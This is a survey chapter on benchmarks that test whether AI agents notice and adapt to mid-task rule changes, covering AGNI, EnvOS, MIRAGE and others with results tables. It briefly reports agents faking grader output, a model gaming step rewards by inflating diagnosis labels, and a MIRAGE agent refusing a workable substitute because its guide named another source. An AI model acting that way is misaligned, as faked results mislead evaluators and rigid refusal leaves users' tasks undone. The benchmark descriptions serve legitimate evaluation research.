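*NovelGridworlds* (Goel, Tatiya and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to classify changes systematically. Its agents collect materials in a small grid world and craft objects, such as a bow from three sticks and three strings. An object change adds something new, such as a fence around the crafting table. An attribute change alters how existing things behave. For example, breaking a log might yield two logs instead of one. An action change either adds a command, such as a jump, or alters an existing one, such as making "turn left" move the agent forward. Goel and colleagues also labelled each change as helpful, harmful or irrelevant to the task.

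These changes did not happen in the middle of a task. A planning agent, which works out a sequence of actions from a description of the world, played ten episodes, and the change came at the start of the sixth. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the change came after two million training steps. Goel and colleagues left changes "at any time during task performance" to future versions. Their environment therefore tests whether an agent can cope with a changed world, but not whether it notices that a half-completed plan no longer works.

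Designing every change by hand limits how many a test can contain. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents ProEvolve, a framework that generates changed environments from a graph. The nodes of the graph are types of data, such as a user's ID or the items in an order, and the links between them include the tools that lead from one to another. A language model proposes an edit to the graph, and the framework updates the database and the tool code to match. Because the graph records dependencies, adding "buy now, pay later" to a shop also adds the payment plans and eligibility checks it needs.

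ProEvolve makes three kinds of change in sequence. It adds a capability, then adds a shortcut, such as one tool that retrieves a purchase history that previously took several steps, and then removes a capability. Starting from one online shop with 51 tools, the researchers generated 50 such sequences. Counting the original as the first of four versions in each sequence, that makes 200 versions, with 3,000 tasks. They also built 20 versions of an airline booking system. Five models from 2025 completed the following shares of the stages in the shop tasks:

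| Model | Original | Capability added | Shortcut added | Capability removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The type of change mattered here too, as all five models did worse after the removal than after the shortcut. GPT-5 made 20.6 tool calls per task after the removal, compared with 8.1 in the original shop. Li, Xie and colleagues attribute the increase to repeated calls to tools that no longer worked.

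The ProEvolve paper also describes the differences between versions as estimates of specific abilities. This is harder to accept, because ProEvolve samples new tasks from each version's graph, so the tasks change along with the shop. Each version also keeps the earlier edits unless a later one removes them, so the final column reflects more than the removal. Like the grid-world changes, these changes happen between versions, so no agent sees a tool disappear partway through a task. A fairer measure of adaptation would give agents the same task in two versions, or change the version during a run.

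### Checks before the test is used

Scripts, meaning simple programs that follow a fixed strategy, can expose many faults before any model takes the test. Four scripts would give these results on the parcels:

| Script | Accepted, parcels 1–20 | Accepted, parcels 21–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the old rule and never changes it | 20 | 0 |
| Starts with a guess and swaps the bays after every rejection | 19 or 20 | 19 |
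| Sends every parcel to bay A | 10 | 10 |
| Chooses at random | about 10 | about 10 |

**The old strategy fails.** For example, the first script's success rate falls from 100% to zero. Some changes in NovelGridworlds would not meet this criterion. One adds an axe that doubles the materials an agent gets from breaking things, but an agent can finish the task without it. The planning agent reached its goal in every episode, at between 0.99 and 1.02 times the original cost, and in some episodes it never used the axe. A good score on this change is therefore weak evidence of adaptation.

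**A new strategy succeeds.** The second script proves that an agent can recover using only the feedback it gets. Without that proof, a failure is hard to interpret. In another NovelGridworlds change, the outer walls turned into fire that killed any agent near it. The reinforcement-learning agent reached its goal in 92% of trials before the change and in none afterwards, even with further training. Goel and colleagues report no other agent's results on this change, so it is unclear whether this agent adapted badly or the new task was close to impossible for it. ProEvolve handles this better because it works through a reference solution when it creates each task.

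**No shortcut avoids the change.** If an agent could retry a rejected parcel without penalty, it could try bay A and then bay B every time and get all 40 accepted without learning either rule. A file containing the new rule would also be a shortcut if the agent could open it. The change also doesn't lower the third script's success rate, because that script never followed the old rule.

**Replays are identical.** Sending the same list of actions to the environment twice should produce the same responses and the same change at the same step. If the feedback involves chance, the evaluator can achieve this by fixing the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. In NovelGridworlds, one change varied between trials because it shuffled the effects of the agent's five actions at random. The success rate fell only from 92% to 80%, and Goel and colleagues suspected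 that some trials had swapped just two actions. In trials where all the actions had changed, they found that reward fell steeply, then recovered after about 200,000 steps. The average had mixed easy changes with hard ones. Using a single fixed shuffle would have avoided this, but the result would have applied only to that shuffle.

### A certified test: EnvOS

EnvOS, the framework from Kadu and colleagues, turns checks like these into a procedure that a changed task must pass before any model attempts it. The researchers write a change as

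```
ρ = (δ, τ, c, g)
```

where *δ* is what changes, *τ* is the trigger, *c* is what the agent gets to see of the change, and *g* is a guard that makes it happen only once. In the parcel test, *δ* is the swap, *τ* is the arrival of parcel 21 and *c* is the ordinary feedback. The guard may seem like a technicality, but if a fault made the bays swap twice, the old rule would be back in force and an agent that had noticed nothing would get full marks.

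EnvOS tests whether an agent relies on stale information. The agent reads a value, the value changes, and the agent then has to make a decision that depends on it. The event that triggers the change is the agent's next relevant request after the application has shown it the old value. If the value changed earlier, the agent would have no outdated value to rely on.

In one application, the agent books a clinic appointment using mail, a calendar and a booking portal, and the location of a session changes after the portal has displayed it. In the other, the agent approves an insurance claim after the policy's payment limit has changed. The correct amount is

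```
approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit)
```

Suppose a customer claims $900 with a $100 deductible. If the payment limit falls from $700 to $500, the correct payment also falls from $700 to $500, and an agent that relies on the old limit gets it wrong. If the limit falls from $1,000 to $900, the correct payment is $800 either way, so an agent that misses the change still succeeds. A sound template can therefore generate some cases that don't test whether the agent adapts, so Kadu and colleagues ran their scripts on every generated case. One script had to complete the task, and deliberately limited ones had to show the failure that the case was meant to expose. A case did not pass if the software could not carry out a check.

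The relevant value changed in every run that the researchers compared. What varied was the information on the screen just before the agent's final decision:

| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link to the record | Current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | not tested | 9 of 10 |
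| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | not tested | 5 of 10 |

The clinic result is strong for such a small sample. Opus 5 succeeded on 15 of the 16 cases when it could see the new location, so the difficulty of booking can't explain why it failed all 16 without help. With a reminder, it followed the link in only one of 16 runs. The advantage of showing the value over giving a reminder remained significant after correcting for the paper's twelve tests (p = 0.003). Sonnet 5's improvement on insurance was significant in its own planned test but not after the correction, and Gemini's was not significant even in its own test.

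Two tests of the same broad kind of change can give opposite impressions of one model. Opus 5 looks careless in the clinic task but careful in the insurance task, where it requested the policy again after the change in all ten runs without extra information. This may be partly because the insurance instructions refer to the policy in force at the time of approval, which hints that the agent should check it, while the clinic instructions have no equivalent phrase.

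Under the earlier distinction, EnvOS mainly tests changes of state. The agent can adapt by reading the record again, whereas in the parcel test it has to work out a new rule from rejections. The payment limit is a borderline case because it is a stored value that also works as a rule for calculating payments. The study can't measure how much the change itself reduced success because the value changed in every compared run. It includes a few runs with no change or an irrelevant one, but too few to measure this effect.

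The procedure also covers the software that grades the agents. During development, the researchers found 11 defects, seven of them in code that had already graded a model's run. They then tested the software with deliberately corrupted records, such as those in which the value had changed before the agent saw it. When OpenAI's GPT-6 designed the cases from the written rules alone, the software counted none of the 26 corrupted records as clean. It did worse when a Gemini agent designed the cases and also wrote the code to generate them. It counted 12 of that agent's 39 corrupted records as clean, while a simple check of the logs counted 30 as clean. The software also wrongly rejected three of 16 sound records. Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the Gemini agent's expected verdicts, so the true error rate is uncertain.

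## Deciding what to tell the agent

After choosing what will change, the evaluator must decide how much to tell the agent, because this determines how a failure can be interpreted. If the agent isn't told about the change and keeps sending red parcels to bay A, it may have missed the change, or it may have noticed the rejections and attributed them to something else. If it was told the new rule, neither explanation applies, and the problem is how it acts on what it knows.

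### Five messages for the parcel test

To adapt, an agent has to notice that the results no longer fit the old rule, work out what changed, and act on that. The more the evaluator tells the agent about the change, the fewer of these steps it has to do alone.

| What the agent hears | Message in the parcel test | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Notice, diagnose and act |
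| Changes may happen | Before parcel 1: "The bays' rules may change during this task." | Notice when, diagnose and act |
| A change has just happened | With parcel 21: "The bays' rules have just changed." | Diagnose and act |
| What changed | With parcel 21: "Bay A now accepts only blue parcels and bay B only red ones." | Act |
| What changed and what to do | The same, plus: "Send blue parcels to bay A and red parcels to bay B." | Carry out the instruction |

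Comparing scores under different messages helps estimate how many parcels an agent loses at each step. Suppose a harder version of the test has four colours and four bays that each accept one colour. An agent gets 8 of the last 20 parcels accepted with no message, 11 when told that the rules have just changed, 18 when told the new rule, and 20 when also told what to do. On these invented figures, it lost about three parcels through trouble noticing the change, seven through trouble diagnosing it, and two through trouble acting on it.

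The version with two bays would separate the steps less clearly, because an agent that knows the rule has changed has only one obvious alternative to try and hardly needs to diagnose the change. With four bays, there are 23 other ways to match colours to bays. In both versions, the new rule also determines the right choice, so telling the agent what changed is almost the same as telling it what to do. The difference is larger in open-ended work. An agent told that a directory is now read-only still has to decide whether to restore access or save its files elsewhere.

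These estimates are rough because a message can affect behaviour in other ways. An agent that expects changes may drop a good rule after one odd result. Even a general instruction to switch after a failure helps somewhat, though it doesn't mention any change.

### How AGNI breaks an assumption

Singh and colleagues measured how much knowing what changed helps an agent. Their software, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), builds changed versions of existing terminal tasks. Terminal tasks can usually be done in many ways, so a change picked at random might affect something the agent never uses. AGNI therefore starts from successful runs.

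GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times, and AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails. GPT-5.5 then reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them that the instructions don't guarantee, such as that a file exists, a tool is available, a directory accepts new files, or a command behaves as usual. It proposes changes that would make one of these assumptions false, then writes the changed environment and a solution that works in it. The instructions and the standard for success stay the same.

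In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background. Successful runs did this with `nohup`, a standard command that keeps a program running after the terminal closes. AGNI added a script that intercepts `nohup` and stops it from launching the server, but the server still starts without `nohup`. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the log, identified `nohup` as the obstacle and launched the server without it. In another, it kept trying to launch the server with `nohup` and never got it working.

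AGNI then checks each changed task. The adapted solution has to succeed and the original solution has to fail, which shows that the task is still possible and that the change matters. GPT-5.5 has to solve the changed task at least once in eight fresh attempts, without being told about the change. Every successful attempt must show the agent adapting. AGNI also rejects the task if the agent cheats in any attempt, for instance by faking the output the grader checks for.

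GPT-5.5 therefore designs, solves and judges the tasks. This could put it at a disadvantage, because the changes target its habits, or help it, because the checks remove any change it never overcame. The changes did at least matter to other models. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, between 90.7% and 99.0% of runs used the part of the environment that had changed, and at most 2.7% of successful runs avoided it.

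AGNI's changes are in place from the first step of the run, so they break an expectation the model had before the run rather than a rule it learned during the run. The results therefore do not show how much harder a task becomes when the agent has already seen the old rule work.

### Seven models on three sets of tasks

Singh and colleagues took 140 tasks from a collection called Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Seven models made five attempts at each task in the same harness. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, first on the original tasks and then on the changed ones with no notice:

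| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
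| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in all three sets, but some lost much more than others. On Endless Terminals and Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but lower than both on the changed ones. On TB-Lite, it was already behind both models on the original tasks. GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 changed places only on Endless Terminals.

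Longer reasoning helped some models more than others. GPT-5.4-mini's success on the changed Endless Terminals tasks rose from 41.5% at low effort to 61.9% at high effort, and GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 22.2% to 35.3%. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, with 74.7% compared with 70.8% at high effort. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached its 74.2% with reasoning switched off. The table shows GPT-5.4-mini at high effort, so too little reasoning does not explain why it fell behind.

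### How much it helps to know what changed

The researchers also ran the Endless Terminals tasks in a disclosed version, in which the instructions state exactly what changed but not how to deal with it. Let *P* be the success rate in each version. They define three measures:

```
adaptation gap    = P(original) − P(changed)
disclosure gain   = P(disclosed) − P(changed)
recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap
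```

Suppose an agent solves 90% of the original tasks, 60% of the changed tasks when it is not told what changed, and 81% when it is told. Its adaptation gap is 30 points and its disclosure gain is 21, so disclosure recovers 70% of the gap. In the actual tests, disclosure recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1% across models. The remaining gap suggests that some agents had trouble acting on the information.

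Disclosing the change spares the agent from having to notice or diagnose it, so the recovery fraction does not separate the two abilities. To separate them, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label every step of the undisclosed runs. A run counted as recognising the change if the agent explicitly treated a result as unexpected, as diagnosing it if the agent identified the cause well enough to guide a response, and as revising if a new strategy got past the obstacle.

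| Share of runs that reached each stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

The two models recognised that something was wrong equally often. Grok-4.20's rate fell about 25 points from recognising the problem to diagnosing it, and only about 8 more from diagnosing to revising. Its main difficulty was finding the cause, which disclosure supplies. The comparison is somewhat uneven because GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort while Grok-4.20 ran in a non-reasoning mode, and GPT-5.5 also judged its own runs.

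Other measurements support this. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. All seven models succeeded more often when they diagnosed the problem before revising their approach. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, succeeded in 64% of the runs where it diagnosed the problem first and 22% of those where it revised without a diagnosis. Even in runs where it found the cause, Mistral-Large-3 completed the task only 57% of the time, compared with 96% for GPT-5.5.

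Even GPT-5.5 sometimes noticed a problem but failed to adapt. One task asks the agent to count the log-file lines that contain words such as "ERROR". In the changed version, the files use a different text encoding, so an ordinary search returns zero without an error message. In one run, GPT-5.5 found the zeros suspicious but repeated the same kind of search and then reported that the words did not occur. In another run, the weaker GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, recognised the encoding and counted correctly.

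### Training agents to adapt

Singh and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to see whether it could learn to adapt. They used two reinforcement-learning methods. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. ECHO also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. The success rates below are for Endless Terminals tasks that the model had not trained on:

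| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| GRPO on original tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| ECHO on original tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% |
| GRPO, half original tasks and half changed versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| GRPO, each task in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| GRPO, each task in both versions, naming the purpose of each command | 64.3% | 37.9% |

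Ordinary GRPO training improved the model's skill at the tasks much more than its ability to adapt, so the adaptation gap grew from 29.2 to 45.8 points. Adding changed tasks to the training narrowed the gap to about 30 points with almost no loss on the original tasks. The model improved further when it had to label each command with its purpose, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, also improved with changed tasks, from 24.6% to 35.5%.

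ECHO, trained only on original tasks, did nearly as well on changed tasks as GRPO did when its training included changed tasks. This may be because a model that has learned to predict the terminal's output can more easily recognise an unusual response. The experiment does not test this explanation directly.

The gains were small on TB-Lite, a different collection of tasks. On the changed tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 2.7% after ordinary training and 5.0% after training on paired tasks. AGNI also made the changes in both the training and test tasks, so the model may have partly learned what AGNI's changes tend to look like.

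Rewarding the individual steps of adaptation worked less well. One scheme rewarded the model for trying new fixes after it had labelled a command as diagnosis or revision. The model then diagnosed or revised soon after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%, but the share of commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%, and its success rate on changed tasks fell to 25.1%. Scoring agents on signs of diagnosis instead of completed tasks could therefore mislead an evaluator.

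### When the agent knows that a change is coming

An evaluator can make detecting the change the agent's whole task. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds with three problems in each. In the change-detection problem, the agent first explores a world without being given a goal and can reset it as often as it likes. It then enters a second version in which one rule changes, and it has to report the step at which the change first occurs. It knows from the start that it will have to find a change, but not what will change or when. A correct answer scores 1, a late answer gets partial credit and an answer that comes before the change scores 0.

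Warrier and colleagues gave AutumnBench to 517 people and five models, including Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. People did better on all three types of problem. The human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt, so the models were compared with a good player rather than a typical one. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

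People reset every world at least once, while Claude never reset 31 of the 43. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had done before. Their overlap averaged 0.64, where 1 means the same sequence of actions, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models. Repeating a sequence shows whether a rule is reliable, and an agent that is unsure of the old rule will struggle to tell when a new one begins. Warrier and colleagues caution that they have not shown resetting caused the higher scores.

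In problems where the agent has to fill in a hidden part of the picture, some models recognised that what they saw contradicted the rules they had learned, but still based their answers on those rules.

AutumnBench measures whether agents notice a change more directly than the parcel test can, but asking about a change warns them to expect one. If an evaluator asks after each parcel whether the rules have changed, the agent will start to look for a change. To find out whether agents notice without help, the evaluator has to infer it from their choices or written reasoning, as Singh and colleagues did. Another drawback is that an agent may be able to earn some of the partial credit by always naming a late step.

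### Instructions that are out of date

The parcel test's instructions leave out the old rule, but agents at work often have manuals or notes that include it, and they can keep using these after the rule has changed. Fu, Qiu and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Blind Following* (2026) with a benchmark called MIRAGE. It gives the agent a guide to the task and, in some conditions, changes the environment so that part of the guide is wrong. For example, roadworks block the recommended route, or the guide describes landmarks in summer and the agent has to find them under snow. The goal stays the same, and there is always another way to reach it.

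In the navigation tasks, five models reached the destination in the following share of 100 attempts per condition:

| Model | Correct guide | Outdated guide | No guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85% | 65% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 24% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58% | 28% | 10% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38% | 15% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 58% | 31% | 32% |

All five models did worse with the outdated guide than with the correct one. Three still did much better with the outdated guide than with none, because most of its directions were still right. Qwen3-235B did about as well with no guide as with the outdated one, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly better with no guide, though with 100 attempts that difference could be due to chance. These are all older models, so the rates are weak evidence of how current agents would do.

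Fu and colleagues also tested a warning that told agents how the guide might be wrong and showed them an example of recovering from such an error. This gives agents more help than a message saying only that changes may happen. In a cooking task where stored ingredients had disappeared, the warning raised success from 48% to 60%. In the three navigation conditions with a faulty guide, success fell by two to six points. When the cooking guide was correct, the warning lowered success from 65% to 58%, and the researchers found that it led agents to doubt accurate instructions. An evaluator who adds a warning should therefore also test it in runs where nothing changes.

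One of their examples shows how strongly a guide can hold an agent to an old plan. The guide's instructions were to harvest corn at the farm, but the corn was not ripe. The agent then saw raw corn on sale in the store but refused to buy any because the guide specified corn from the farm, and it started to prepare the dish without corn. The agent had noticed the problem and found the solution, but it treated the guide's directions as part of the goal.

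### Notices during the run

A notice can also arrive while the agent is working. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the message that a change has just happened. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has to find out which objects switch on a machine. At first the machine needs two objects together, such as A and B. After a set number of successes, the rule silently changes so that C alone switches it on.

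Some of the agents had a monitor, a smaller model that read their recent messages and judged whether a rule that used to work had stopped working. If so, it sent the agent a message saying that the rule appeared to have changed and suggesting that the agent retest the objects. The monitor did not have the new rule, so it could not reveal it.

When the new rule was as simple as this, agents that kept experimenting after the change hardly needed the notice. They got 97.5% of their answers right with no added structure and 97.9% with both a monitor and a written plan for the investigation. When the new rule required three objects together, the monitor and the plan helped more, with the plan accounting for 94% of the improvement in these runs. The monitor helped mainly by making agents less likely to stop too early. These results suggest that telling a capable agent that something has changed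 may help much less than giving it a systematic way to find out what changed.

The delivery of a notice can also vary. *ARE* (Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025) describes a platform for building simulated environments, one of which imitates a phone with email, chat and a calendar. Time passes while the agent works, and events happen whether or not it acts. The evaluator chooses which events trigger a notification:

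| Level | What the agent receives notifications about |
|---|---|
| Low | Messages from the user only |
| Medium | Also emails, chat messages and calendar events |
| High | Every event |

At any level, the agent can also check for new information without being told to, for example by opening the inbox. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to forward a password as soon as his mother sends it. The agent has asked her in a chat and looks for the answer there, but she replies by email. The agent learns of the email at its next step if it gets a notification; otherwise, it has to think of checking another app.

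These events change the environment's state but not its rules. The same settings would also suit a rule change, because they let the evaluator vary the notice the agent gets without changing the task. In the parcel test, the new rule could appear on a notice board that the agent can read at any time, with or without an alert. The agent would have to check the board, but it would not have to infer the rule from rejections. EnvOS's clinic test suggests that checking is a real obstacle, since the agent there almost never opened the record that a reminder linked to.

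### Knowing the rule and breaking it anyway

An agent may not follow a new rule even when it knows the rule, as tests with atomic chess show. Atomic chess uses the board, pieces and notation of ordinary chess, but a capture sets off an explosion that also removes pieces on adjacent squares. In *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti collected 200 positions in which the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder in atomic chess. They gave these to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with the atomic rule written out in full, and measured how far each chosen move lowered the player's chance of winning.

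On average, the models' moves lost between 2.1 and 4.6 times as much value under the atomic rule as under ordinary rules in the same positions. In some cases, a model worked out that a move was bad under the stated rule and played it anyway, which the researchers call unpropagated refutation.

Co and Konuganti report in *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* that performance collapsed when they removed the rule from the prompt. More reasoning reduced but did not close the gap. The models were evidently using the rule, but not consistently enough to override habits from ordinary chess.

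The ratios describe a worst case, because the researchers chose positions where those habits lead to disaster. The effect was hidden in an unfiltered set of positions. Part of the gap may also come from the game itself, since one explosion can decide an atomic game and mistakes may do more damage. As in AGNI, the unfamiliar rule applies from the start, so it conflicts with the model's training rather than with anything it learned during the run. Such habits would affect the parcel test less, because nothing in a model's training favours bay A for red parcels.

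### Whether silence is fair

An agent that keeps following a rule after it has worked twenty times is behaving sensibly, but a test that changes the rule without notice may penalise it for that. People at work often get some notice when a procedure changes. An agent that rechecked every rule before every action would also be slow and expensive to run, so a test that rewards constant rechecking could favour a less practical agent.

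Defenders of such tests reply that real changes often come without notice. Besides software updates, Singh and colleagues cite configuration errors, which can be hard to trace. GPT-5.5 rated how plausible their 345 changes were and gave 72% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5, where 4 means a recognisable change in real deployments. It gave none the lowest score. These ratings are weaker evidence because GPT-5.5 had designed the changes itself. They also concern whether a condition could occur, not whether it would occur unannounced.

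The objection is right about errors that no agent could avoid. Alderete and colleagues found such errors in their own test. In some runs, the agent's last success before it answered also triggered the new rule, so its answer fitted everything it had seen, but the grader marked it wrong. When the rule changed after three successes, this happened in 9% to 22% of runs, depending on the type of agent. They therefore also reported accuracy for only the runs in which the agent had seen at least one result under the new rule.

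The objection is much weaker once the agent has seen evidence of the change. If its parcels keep coming back, it doesn't need an announcement to see that its choices have stopped working.

How much to say also depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Disclosing the change is more realistic if the deployed agent will receive release notes, while withholding it is more realistic if updates can arrive unannounced. Testing both versions doubles the number of runs but makes failures easier to interpret. If an agent succeeds with the notice and fails without it, it was able to do the changed task but struggled to find out what had changed.

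## Choosing the moment of change and the control run

The bays in the parcel test swap when parcel 21 arrives, but the evaluator could pick another trigger. The swap could wait until the agent has sorted ten parcels in a row correctly, or it could follow an event in the warehouse, such as a lorry that comes once bay A holds ten parcels. Each trigger makes some things equal between agents and leaves others unequal:

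| Trigger | Parcel example | Same for every agent | Can differ between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step | Parcel 21 arrives | Practice before the change, parcels left after it | How well the agent knows the old rule |
| Performance criterion | Ten acceptances in a row | A minimum of success under the old rule | Amount of practice, length of context, parcels left |
| Event in the task | The lorry collects from bay A | The stage that the work has reached | Knowledge of the old rule, practice, context, parcels left |

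### What each trigger leaves unequal

If the rule changes at a fixed step, some agents may not have learned the old rule by then, so they have nothing to unlearn. The evaluator can at least check whether each agent has learned it. In AdaExploreBench, Wang and colleagues ask each model just before the change which features matter and in which direction. They keep this exchange out of the model's later context so that the question can't influence its choices.

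Changes at fixed steps can also become predictable, especially at regular intervals, as in the grid game whose conditions shift every 25 steps. Varying their position from task to task makes them harder to predict. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) does this with 26 changes, placing the first one in each series between tasks 5 and 13. The changes are still deterministic if every agent gets them at the same positions.

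Changing the rule only after the agent meets a performance criterion, as in standard card sorting, ensures that the agent has shown some mastery of the old rule. But a slow learner then reaches the change with a longer context and, if the run has a fixed length, fewer steps left to recover. If the rule changes repeatedly, the agent may also learn that a long streak of successes comes before a change.

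The agent's behaviour also determines whether the change happens. In the machine experiment by Alderete and colleagues, the third success triggered the new rule, but the agent could stop and answer at any time. The plain agent ended 17 of its 110 runs before the third success, so the rule never changed in those runs, and all of them scored full marks. Another 12 runs ended exactly on the third success, which made an error unavoidable.

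An agent with a written plan for its investigation got 77.3% of all its answers right, compared with 87.3% for the plain agent. But in runs with evidence of the new rule, it got 98.7% right, about the same as the plain agent. The plan looked harmful mainly because 24 of that agent's runs stopped exactly at the switch, twice as many as for the plain agent. Raising the threshold causes a different problem. When the researchers tried five, seven and nine successes, the plain agent tended to stop at around four, before the rule changed.

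A test can trigger the change when a chosen event occurs, so that it comes at the same stage of the task however long an agent takes to get there. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested policies, the programs that turn a robot's camera images into movements. It changed the scene when the robot's gripper first came close to the object it had to grasp, so the change came mid-reach for both fast and slow policies. Some runs never got that far. In roughly 88% to 97% of runs, depending on the policy, the change occurred and the policy then observed the scene again. The researchers kept the other runs in the success rate and reported these shares next to it. This is fairer than dropping those runs, which would leave out many failures of a policy that often fails early.

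A visible event may also alert the agent to the rule change. If the agent sees the lorry leave and its next parcel comes back, it can easily guess that the two are connected.

### Comparing moments over equal windows

Suppose an agent makes one error while it learns the old rule and needs six rejections before it adapts to the new one. After that it makes no mistakes. Here are its results on the 40 parcels with an early and a late change:

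| | Change at parcel 21 | Change at parcel 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted before the change | 19 of 20 | 33 of 34 |
| Accepted after the change | 14 of 20 (70%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| Accepted overall | 33 of 40 (82.5%) | 33 of 40 (82.5%) |

The agent needs the same six rejections in both tests, but its score after the change makes it look adaptable in one and unable to adapt in the other. The overall score doesn't show when the change happened. A change at parcel 38 would be even more misleading, because the agent would lose only the last three parcels and score 90% overall, its best result, without having adapted.

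Evaluators should therefore compare moments of change over equal windows, meaning the same number of steps after each change. If the late test continues to parcel 54, the agent again gets 14 of 20 accepted. The windows also have to be long enough for slow agents to recover. If both covered only six parcels, the agent would score 0% in each, as would any agent that never adapts.

Even when the windows are equal, the agents' histories differ. An agent whose rule changes at parcel 35 has 34 results under the old rule in its context, while one whose rule changes at parcel 21 has 20. The agent with the later change has had more practice and has more text to work through. An evaluator could separate these two effects by giving some agents 20 parcels followed by unrelated jobs that take up as much text as 14 more parcels.

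Some evidence suggests that agents recover differently late in a task. *AndroidFlux* (2026) examines 312 runs in which agents operating a phone had made a mistake. Returning the agent to the step before the mistake and letting it try again raised success by 8.76 percentage points for the earliest mistakes but only 3.41 for the latest. Leaving the mistake in place and giving the agent one correct recovery action had almost no effect on early mistakes but raised success by 5.86 points for late ones. The direction of this effect was the same for 17 of 18 models. The paper's explanation is that late mistakes come after a long history. Because these were the agents' own mistakes, the result is only indirect evidence about changed rules.

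Late changes may also leave more work to undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) varies when a user revises a request, and later revisions lead to more wasted actions. The parcel test leaves nothing to undo because accepted parcels stay accepted. In a task where later steps build on earlier ones, a test with a late change would measure repair work as well as adaptation.

### Why a control run is necessary

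An agent can get worse during a long run even if no rule changes. An evaluator who only compares its scores before and after a rule change would then attribute the whole decline to the change. A no-change control is a run that matches the test run except that the old rule stays in force. It shows how much of the decline would have happened anyway.

Wang and colleagues aligned all their episodes at the change point, because averaging episodes that change at different moments would obscure the drop. The six models that had learned something scored 26.9 points lower on average in the first batch of cases after the change. In the last two batches, each was still 6.9 to 19.2 points below its own earlier level. But Llama 3.1 8B, which had hardly learned the original rule, also declined and was near random choice by the end. The researchers suspect the long context was responsible. Long context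 could also explain some of the stronger models' lasting loss. Comparing each batch with the same batch in episodes where the rule stays the same would show whether it does.

The control is most informative if it shares the test run's history. Zhang and colleagues first ran each case without a change and recorded the robot's actions. They then restarted from the same state, replayed those actions up to the trigger, and changed the scene. This gave them 8,000 matched pairs for each of fourteen policies. Every policy did worse with the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 points.

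Pairs also reveal changes in individual cases that averages hide. A policy called MolmoAct2 solved 6,427 cases without the change. With the change, it failed 1,336 of those, about a fifth, but solved 264 that it had failed without it. Its success rate fell by a net 13.4 percentage points.

With a language-model agent, the evaluator can branch the session by saving it just before the change point and resuming it twice, once with the new rule and once with the old. Both branches start with the same context, so the agents can't differ in what they learned beforehand. They may still behave differently by chance, because language models usually sample their words at random. Resuming the unchanged branch several times shows how large these chance differences are. The evaluator can attribute a difference between the branches to the rule change only if it is clearly larger than that.

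### Varying the moment on matched runs

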